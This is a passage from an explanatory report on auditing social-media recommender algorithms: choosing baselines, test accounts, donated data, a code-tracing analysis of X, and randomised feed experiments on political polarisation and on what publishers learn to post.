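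1. Write down the claim before looking at any results, including the people, period, feed and posts it covers. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.
2. Choose a baseline, which is the exposure the posts would have had under some other rule.
3. Collect the feeds and the baseline data for the same period.
4. Compare them, and work out how large a difference chance could produce. If a newspaper supplies 10% of the eligible posts, a random selection of 35 would contain three or four of its posts on average, but one or six would be unremarkable.
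5. Test other explanations for any difference that remains.

### One outlet, two opposite results

Amplification is a post's or source's share of the ranked feed divided by its share of the baseline. A value above 1 means extra exposure, and a value below 1 means reduced exposure. In this invented example, a news outlet supplies 12% of the posts in the ranked feed:

| Baseline | Outlet's share of the baseline | Amplification |
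|---|---|---|
| All eligible posts | 10% | 12 / 10 = 1.2 |
| Chronological feed | 25% | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |

The company could correctly announce that its ranking gives the outlet 20% more exposure than its output would suggest, and the outlet could also be right to complain that the ranking has cut its exposure by about half compared with a chronological feed. The outlet has a large share of the chronological feed because many users follow it and it posts just before they check their feeds.

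The eligible posts are the better baseline for testing whether the ranking favours the outlet's posts over others it could have chosen. Comparison with the chronological feed shows what readers gain or lose by leaving the ranked feed on. But newest-first order favours outlets that post often, so a fall from 25% to 12% may partly correct an advantage the outlet got by posting all day.

As in the example with three parties, the result depends on whether the auditor takes the pool before or after the eligibility rules apply. If the outlet wrote 16% of all posts before the rules removed some of them, its amplification relative to everything posted is only 0.75. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because they don't know which posts the rules removed. Counting posts also ignores their position. If most of the outlet's posts appear in the top three places, its share of readers' attention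 is probably higher than 12%.

Public view counts also don't show how many views came from the recommender. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 videos about two protest movements. Media organisations posted 1.6% of the videos but received 19% of the views, about 12 times their share of the videos. They also received 56% of the views of videos showing violence. The recommender may account for only part of that advantage, because established media have many followers and people also reach videos through searches and shared links. TikTok for Science has therefore asked users to donate their viewing histories.

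### Ways of collecting the evidence

| Method | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Which rules and signals exist | Parts are missing, or the company runs something else |
| Scraping public posts | What people posted, and how many views and likes it got | It does not show what any one person saw |
| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to controlled behaviour | The accounts behave unlike people, and the platform may block them |
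| Data donated by users | What real people received | Volunteers are unusual, and their own choices shape their feeds |
| Data provided by the platform | Records that outsiders could not collect | The company decides what to include |
| Internal experiments | Whether a change in the ranking caused a difference | Outsiders seldom see the results, and users affect one another |

Auditors rarely examine source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one study of source code, and that study did not examine a recommender.

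Test accounts are much more common. Auditors can give two accounts the same age and location and vary only what they watch, but they also need to check that the platform responds to the difference. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts that watched either left-leaning or right-leaning channels. To check whether this had affected TikTok's recommendations, the researchers requested a set and ended the session before any video could play, since watching one might have changed the feed. They retrained the accounts that failed this check and excluded those that failed again. This makes the comparison cleaner but limits the findings to users whose politics TikTok can detect.

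*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. It also points out that automated accounts lack the authenticity and diversity of real users. A single audit is therefore weak evidence about a feed a year later, even if it was done correctly.

Donated data comes from real people, but it reflects both the recommender's influence and their own. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump in viewing histories that the *Washington Post* analysed before the 2024 American election. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that supplied the data, asked how much of the gap came from the algorithms and how much from what people wanted. Viewing histories alone cannot separate the two, because a man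 who watches every Trump video to the end will be shown more of them.

European law gives some researchers a right to platform data, but they must still check that the data is complete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what users see with what researchers can retrieve through the platforms' data interfaces. Gaps matter most when they affect one group more than another. For example, if an interface omits a fifth of a small party's posts, an auditor will underestimate the party's output by a fifth and overestimate its amplification by about a quarter.

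Companies can get more direct evidence from A/B tests. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Twitter's own study found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note that platforms restrict outsiders' access to the results of such tests. They add that the two groups of users in a test are never fully separate. If the new ranking makes a post popular, users who still have the old ranking may see it too, and the experiment will understate the difference.

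Internal experiments can also put people at risk. In August 2026, American senators questioned TikTok about a test that had withheld a safety feature of its algorithm from some users. One of them was reportedly a teenager who died by suicide (Bell, 2026, *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment that held back an algorithm safety*). An outside auditor who asks for more experiments should also ask who reviews them and when the company must stop one.

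### TikTok before the 2024 American election

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 TikTok accounts each week from 30 April to early November 2024. Each account ran on its own phone, with a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, 18 accounts played up to 400 videos from channels supporting one party, while the other three, in Georgia, skipped this stage. For the next six days, all the accounts played whatever the "For You" feed recommended. The researchers collected 284,093 recommendations.

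Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. Most of that gap came from videos attacking the account's own party, which Democratic accounts saw 14.2% of the time and Republican accounts 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The 7.5% is evidently a gap in percentage points, since these shares add up to 17.1% for Democratic accounts and 8.1% for Republican ones.

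The researchers also tested whether the Republican advantage arose because attacks on Democrats were more popular. They built 48 models that recommended videos using only public data such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. All of them predicted a much smaller Republican advantage than the one observed in the accounts' recommendations. But TikTok also uses unpublished signals, which the researchers could not test.

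The training videos may explain some of the gap. The researchers matched the channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may therefore have inferred an interest in politicians from one group of accounts and an interest in influencers from the other. An audit that used influencers for both parties could test this.

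Other limits are practical. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers report that only 323 of their 567 attempted runs were usable, partly because the Texas phones lost their connection in late July and August. To keep the comparison fair, they paired accounts from the same state and week and counted the same number of videos for each. After 11 November, TikTok's stricter bot detection prevented them from continuing.

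The researchers could classify only the 22.8% of distinct videos that had English transcripts, and they could have missed a message in a picture or a song. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* addresses this problem in a test around a German election by including party colours, song lyrics and hashtags in its instructions for classifying videos. The instructions also mention that people may use a party's symbols ironically.

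In 2023 the same team found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's political recommendations in the United States. This makes it less likely that their methods always produce a right-leaning result. It also shows why a finding about one platform is weak evidence about another.

### X before the 2025 German election

Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, used a much smaller set-up. Two test accounts followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. For four weeks in January 2025, the researchers saved the first 35 posts of each account's feed every half-hour. They used the parties' shares of all posts by 436 politicians as the baseline:

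| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in the "For You" feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1% | 0.08 |

These differences are large, but the baseline is an imperfect comparison because it includes posts by hundreds of politicians whom the accounts did not follow. If the eight AfD politicians they did follow posted unusually often, the AfD would have had a large share of the feed even if the ranking did not favor it. Comparing the feeds with a chronological list of posts by the 64 followed politicians would show how much this matters.

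The accounts also had nearly identical feeds, so the roughly 94,000 feed positions they supplied show little more than what X recommended to one kind of user. A study of X during the 2024 American election used 120 test accounts and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from posts outside their own networks, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

AfD posts drew more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, and engagement with them had roughly doubled since the weeks before 20 December, when Musk began to support the party publicly. Prama and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical model that estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. Over the four weeks, an AfD post appeared in each account's feed about 1.1 more times than its engagement and the other factors would predict, and a BSW post about four more times.

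SPD and Green posts had no significant advantage. The model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, and 6% without the party labels, so most of what determined a post's exposure was not in the model.

If likes explain the gap, X is still responsible, because it chose to rank posts by predicted reactions and that ranking produced the gap. The ranking might have had nothing to do with the gap if, instead, one party had posted more or the researchers had set up the accounts badly. Likes also depend on earlier exposure, so an auditor who adjusts for them may remove part of the effect she is trying to measure.

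### Reading X's code backwards

Audits with test accounts can reveal an imbalance but not the component that causes it. Bekavac and Mayer looked for such components in X's 2025 code, which has about 615,000 lines. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files and checked the results themselves. Their method, the "backwards walk", starts from the finished timeline and follows each decision back to its source:

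1. List the components that X describes as active or recently changed, such as Grok's labels and the paid checkmark.
2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each component.
3. Check that the product actually calls the component, and set aside any code that it never reaches.
4. Trace every signal the component uses until its source turns up in the repository or the trail leaves the published code.
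5. Assign the component to one of four classes, and record each missing source as a dead end.

They found 13 dead ends:

| Class | What an outsider can learn | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The 48-hour age limit | None |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts, which X can override | The 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok and other components; the settings and data behind the reputation score |
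| III: interface only | That a decision happens and what signals it produces, but not how | The service that attaches Grok's labels | Two ranking models; the interest-similarity scores; the system that produces Grok's labels; the topic codes; the index of "evergreen" videos |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts | That list; the definitions of Grok's labels; the source of the checkmarks that X does not sell as Blue; the video product behind a carousel in the feed |

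The most important decisions are among the hardest for outsiders to inspect. X's published code lists the reactions that X predicts but sets all 30 weights to zero, so it doesn't show which reactions X rewards. An auditor can see that a filter removes posts labelled as spam, but not what Grok classifies as spam or how often it is wrong. The name of a label is a poor guide to what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer point to Meta's Muse agent, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

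The check in step 3 kept the researchers from reporting old mechanisms as gaps in the current system. X had left three feed-building pipelines from 2023 in the repository, although the 2025 product no longer ran them. Their files referred to 36 settings that no longer existed anywhere in the code. One of these settings had let posts by verified authors reach strangers even when nobody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed the author.

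They did find a remaining link between payment and reach. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a Blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers are gone, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. X could show how much the status matters by scoring the same posts with and without it.

X may also have some of the records that an election audit needs. Grok can label a post's politics as left, right or neutral, and the code can log how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, though this logging is off by default. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. Counts for groups of users would help auditors, but records for individual users could reveal their political interests.

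Posts and videos on the "evergreen" lists can reach the feed by extra routes, some of which cross national borders, though these routes are also off by default. The code contains no criteria for choosing what goes on the lists. If X turned the routes on, someone could give favoured material extra exposure by adding it to a list, without changing any ranking weights.

To close the gaps, Bekavac and Mayer ask platforms to release:

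- the instructions, training goals and error rates for language models that label posts
- the values in use for weights and switches, including those that differ between experimental groups
- a list of the pipelines that actually run, with unused code removed or marked
- new versions of the code whenever the live system changes

Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, far more often than X has updated this repository. A language model may label the same post differently a second time, so even full disclosure would not make Grok's labels reproducible. Auditors therefore also need the labels X stored when it ranked the posts.

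Platforms could give sensitive material, such as spam thresholds, only to approved researchers and regulators, who can find exactly what to request in the list of dead ends. But the list applies only to the 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the 2026 repository, so someone would have to repeat their analysis on it.

### Audits that start from a harm

The systemic risks in EU law, such as harm to elections or mental well-being, are too broad to measure directly. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, propose breaking each risk into scenarios that specify the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In their example, a young adult in a personal crisis gets too much content about self-harm in a social media timeline, which could worsen mental health crises among young adults.

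Before writing scenarios, the auditors study the platform and assemble a team. TikTok's "For You" feed, "Following" page and search suggestions, for instance, have separate recommenders, so the team has to decide which one to test. The team should include people who know the system and people it may harm, some of whom may not use the platform. After choosing the most pressing scenarios, the team develops several possible measurements for each and selects the best. It should report its work in enough detail for others to repeat it, and recommend remedies.

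One possible scenario for the council election is that residents aged 18 to 24 who use the default feed see less about the candidates than older residents do, and are therefore less likely to vote. Feed data could test whether they see less about the candidates. Testing the effect on voting needs separate research because, as Meßmer and Degeling stress, showing that content spreads on a platform does not prove that it affects people's lives.

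They also warn of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they do and avoid responsibility. Under EU law, companies assess their own risks, then choose and pay the contractors who audit their compliance. Meßmer and Degeling expected these contractors to check mainly whether a company had done an assessment, not whether its methods were sound. Independent researchers and regulators can ask harder questions, but researchers often have less access to internal data.

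Isola found a mismatch in TikTok's 2025 risk report between its removal figures and the danger of repetition. An auditor working from a checklist could miss this and record that TikTok had identified the risk, adopted a safeguard and supplied figures. A better auditor would ask what result would have counted as a failure. For repetition, failure might mean showing more than a set number of videos in a row that dwell on the same distressing theme.

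A company can still engage in audit-washing by choosing scenarios it expects to pass. Publishing the scenarios it rejected, with reasons, would make this harder, and so would letting outsiders add their own.

### The evidence needed to call a recommender biased

An auditor who wants to call a recommender biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense should have at least:

- a stated standard of fairness, and a baseline that fits it
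- a difference in exposure that recurs across accounts and weeks and is too large to be due to chance
- checks that the difference does not come merely from what people posted, what users chose or how the auditor collected the data
- a reason why those who lost exposure had a fair claim to it

The auditor does not have to prove that anyone intended the result, because technical and emergent bias can arise without intent. She also does not have to identify the exact component responsible, although the company will need to find it to fix the problem. Code alone is not enough evidence. The 2023 multipliers for paying authors show that X built a way to favour them, but an auditor would still need evidence that X used it and that it changed what people saw.

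The outlet with 12% of the ranked feed does not yet have a case, even though its share is half what it would be in a chronological feed. It would have to explain why posting often, or at the right moment, entitles it to the larger share. Its complaint would be much stronger if the ranking had cut its posts more sharply than those of similar outlets with similar posting habits.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) reported "a significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm" in their preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, they call it a skew and state that their data cannot determine the mechanism. The later wording fits the evidence better because the difference recurred in all three states, but the unequal training channels remain a possible cause.

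They would also need to defend a standard. If supporters of both parties should get equal amounts of material favoring their own side, TikTok treated Democratic accounts worse. A supporter of deliberative democracy might instead want everyone to see more opposing views. By that measure the Democratic accounts had the better feed, unless the attacks they received were too crude to count as arguments.

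## Finding out what selection does to people and to publishers

An audit can show that a feed gave one party's supporters more friendly material than the other's, but not whether this changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers run randomised experiments on people's feeds. The main experiments changed different things, for people who started from different positions, which may be why their results seem to contradict one another. In one, ranking had no detectable effect on political attitudes, in another it made people's opinions more conservative, and in a third a different ranking made people feel warmer towards the opposing party.

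### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

During the 2020 American election campaign, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments on its platforms. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the one that tested feed ranking. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, while the others kept the ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook alone.

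The volunteers with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet after three months they did not differ significantly from the control group in political knowledge, polarisation on issues or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one).

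According to AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*, Meta and some headlines presented such findings as evidence that social media algorithms do not harm democracy by polarising people. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's own announcement, limits the claim to the people who agreed to take part. Caution is also needed because these people already used the ranked feed, many for years, and three months without it may not undo its earlier effects. Their friends also kept the ranked feed and went on sharing what they found there.

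### Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta's post-election "break glass" measures included 63 changes to Facebook's feed. The control group therefore had an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the study.

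Bagchi and colleagues measured the effect with Meta's data on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after election day. This matters because Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A simple calculation shows how much of that gap the emergency changes might explain. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 10% of the chronological feed, and therefore 5.9% of the ranked one. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, that share would have averaged about 6.8% without them, still 32% less than in the chronological feed. The estimate is crude because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates of most of the changes are not public.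 But it suggests that accounting for the criticism makes the difference between the feeds smaller and does not reverse it.

The consequences for the finding on attitudes are harder to estimate. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarises people and the emergency version did not, the experiment would have missed the effect. The journal *Science*, which published the study, acknowledged in an editorial that the measures might have influenced the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, from later in the dispute, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. Guess and colleagues had warned that another ranking system might give different results, but readers could not tell from this general warning that the system had changed during the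 study.

Bagchi and colleagues point out that academics register their research plans in advance, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. In later research, a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed while the study ran. Meta had an obvious reason for its changes other than the study, but outsiders should not have to guess a company's motives to interpret an experiment.

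### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues worked without the platform's help and tested switching feeds in both directions. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X through YouGov, 76% of whom were using the ranked "For You" feed and 24% the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

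The results below show why it matters where people start:

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
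| Negative towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on all three political questions, and ended up close to those who had been using it all along. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to being more conservative than about 55% of it. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations.

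Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. The group that began with the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, so a lack of participants does not explain the difference. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation, which matches the results from Facebook. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

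Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of both feeds. News outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the ranked one. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost more than half of their share. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts' share rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. Frequent posting may explain part of the news outlets' larger share of the chronological feed, but activists can also post often, and their share was higher in the ranked feed.

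### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal activists or news outlets. The researchers then compared what people's chronological feeds contained at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of those who had switched to the ranked feed than in the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological one. People who switched back would therefore have continued to see posts from these accounts.

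Most participants in the Facebook experiment may have been in a similar position. Ranking had already influenced which pages and groups they followed, so their chronological feed was not the one they would have had if their feeds had never been ranked.

The explanation is convincing but incomplete, because nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The experiment showed that the new follows would affect a chronological feed, but not how long the new opinions would last. The comparison of chronological feeds also relies on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end.

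Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who began with the chronological feed had chosen it, since the ranked feed is X's default. These users were older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But traits that the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control, could have led people both to avoid the algorithm and to react more strongly when they were assigned to it. Assigning new users to one feed or the other from their first day would resolve this question, but only X could easily do that.

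The conservative direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which happened to be more conservative at the time. In another country, the same method could favour a different side. X has also rewritten its ranking since then, so the experiment did not measure the feed people have now.

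### Moving hostile posts up or down

Both experiments replaced one whole feed with another, which changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed people less incivility but more untrustworthy content.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that kept X's ranking except for polarising political posts. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post with at least four counted as polarising. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that left their feeds alone for three days, then reordered the posts for some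 of them for a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the feed with fewer polarising posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

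Piccardi and colleagues compare the first shift to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison overstates the result, because the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees, and nobody knows whether the warmth lasted. The participants also had a lot of politics in their feeds in the months before an election, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from such conditions. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be an odd coincidence if the posts had no effect.

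Whether cleaner feeds hurt the platform is less clear than it first seemed. The 2024 version reported no significant effect on engagement. But in the version that *Science* published in 2025, people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

In a larger, six-month trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Some rankings raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and one brought in posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit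 but about 19 seconds more a day on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences.

Three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance showed significant effects. Chance alone would produce about one such result in every two studies of this size, so three are hard to dismiss. Polarisation also fell at least a little under all five rankings. But detecting an effect this small takes thousands of participants, so a smaller experiment that finds nothing could easily have missed it.

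One of the five rankings added news from 95 reliable and politically varied sources, which made up at most 15% of the feed. It was one of the two that clearly reduced polarisation, but participants did no better on questions about the news. That result should concern anyone who hopes to inform voters by putting the newspaper's comparison of council candidates in their feeds. Voters may remember a comparison they need for a decision next week more easily than general news, but a platform should test whether they do.

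People's own opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. Someone may keep her own moderate views and still conclude from her feed that the other party hates her. In a lecture covered by Lloyd (2026) in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel compares social media to a "funhouse mirror" that distorts society's reflection. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment on what people believe about others, run on Bluesky around the same election. In it, 2,000 supporters of the two parties received an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified toxic and morally charged political posts, and the feed that gave less weight to extreme users reduced this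 without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

YouTube has a reputation for drawing viewers towards extremes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does in four experiments with 8,883 participants, using a website that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos.

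In the first three studies, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by six percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Opinions hardly moved, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifts appeared only in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The opening video influenced moderates more than the recommendations did. So the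 videos could persuade people, but changing the recommendations from an even two-two split between liberal and conservative videos to a three-one split made little difference.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers compared a "rabbit hole", a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos, with sequences that stayed at one level. The rabbit hole did not make people's views more extreme, according to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Unlike this sequence, YouTube's actual recommendations tended to be slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

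Liu and colleagues collected their data from 2021 onwards, after YouTube had changed its algorithm in response to criticism. They say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small number of susceptible people. Their results are good evidence against the claim that a few evenings on YouTube radicalise viewers in general. The results have little bearing on the European Commission's "rabbit hole" findings against TikTok, which concern users' well-being rather than their politics.

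### What remains of the filter bubble

Pariser's filter bubble hypothesis is about what users see, but many people add that this makes users more extreme or less informed. Pappalardo and colleagues distinguish a filter bubble, which affects one person, from an echo chamber, in which a group reinforces its own opinions. A person with like-minded friends can be in an echo chamber without any algorithm.

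In late 2020, about half of what American adults saw on Facebook came from politically like-minded sources and less than 15% from opposing ones, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. These figures reflect whom people choose to follow as well as how Facebook ranks posts, so they do not isolate the effect of ranking.

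On political opinion, comparisons with chronological feeds mostly go against Pariser's prediction. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points out that in the Facebook experiment, ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources. On X, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones. But the ranked feed also favoured activists from people's own side, so it was not simply more balanced. Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Twitter also amplified hostility between the political camps, so a deliberative democrat would still have reason to object to it.

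Evidence for the claim about effects is also weak. The YouTube experiments found little short-term change. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) used two large surveys, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, that questioned the same Americans repeatedly and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study did not randomly assign people to use social media, and it concerns the platforms as a whole, including people's friends and the accounts they chose. Still, its findings make it hard to believe that the average user loses touch with the facts.

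The hypothesis holds up better for material that people don't react to. In X's ranked feed, posts from news outlets on both sides largely disappeared. A resident of our town who relies on that feed will probably still hear from people who disagree with her about the council, but she is more likely to miss the newspaper's report on what the council decided. Pariser worried about losing opposing opinions, but losing plain reporting fits the definition of an informational barrier just as well. An experiment that measures only polarisation will not detect that loss.

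### What ranking teaches the people who post

Every experiment described so far changed what some people saw without changing the supply of posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that this misses half of the problem. On this account, ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and over time the supply changes for everyone. The political scientist Kevin Munger made a related point about the Facebook experiment, calling the search for effects on individual users' attitudes a holdover from the age of broadcasting.

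An invented example shows how large such a change could be and why an experiment might miss it. Suppose 10% of the posts about a town are angry, and the ranked feed gives an angry post 1.5 times as many views as a calm one. Each month, authors adjust what they write in proportion to the views each kind received. The ratio of angry posts to calm ones then grows by half every month:

1/9 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 1.27

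After six months there are 1.27 angry posts for every calm one, so 56% of all posts are angry. A researcher then randomly assigns readers to chronological or ranked feeds, and finds that 56% of the posts in the chronological feeds are angry, compared with 65% in the ranked ones. She correctly reports that ranking makes a difference of less than ten percentage points. But without ranking, the figure would have been 10% for both groups, so even people who have never used the ranked feed are reading more angry posts because of it.

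Real authors do not adjust so mechanically. A newspaper has a reputation to protect, and many people post for their friends without looking at the view count. It is also hard to learn what works, because virality is unpredictable, as Narayanan emphasises in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. An editor whose angry headline did well one day may see the next one fail. This probably slows adjustment more for small publishers, who have few posts to learn from, than for a political party that can test hundreds.

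The best-known evidence comes from Facebook's 2018 change. According to the company's own researchers, publishers and political parties made their posts angrier to suit the new weights. Shaw adds that the change gave priority to posts reshared by people socially and ideologically close to the reader. A publisher could therefore gain by writing for one camp to share among themselves. The researchers' warnings are valuable because they had access to the data and no obvious interest in embarrassing their employer. But the warnings do not separate the effect of the weights from that of increasingly bitter politics. Similarly, the extremist Italian pages in Giglietto's study posted more after Facebook demoted political content, but they may have had other reasons to do so.

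Models and laboratory experiments support parts of the argument. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models the feedback loop between what users do and what the ranking makes visible. In the model, giving more weight to likes and shares increases misinformation and polarisation. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, hundreds of people interacted with rankings that changed in response to their activity, and popularity again favoured the extremes. Both studies examine feedback between readers and rankings, but neither shows journalists changing what they write.

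To learn how exposure affects what authors write next, a researcher needs authors who received more or less exposure for reasons unrelated to what they wrote. Moehring found such a case in Reddit's published code, where the formula that orders posts contains a sudden jump. Two nearly identical posts on either side of the jump can get very different ranks. Comparing them isolates the effect of rank on the attention a post receives, and the same method could show whether authors whose posts ranked higher by chance go on to write more posts like them. The finding is also a good reason to publish ranking code, because outsiders could not have found the jump without it.

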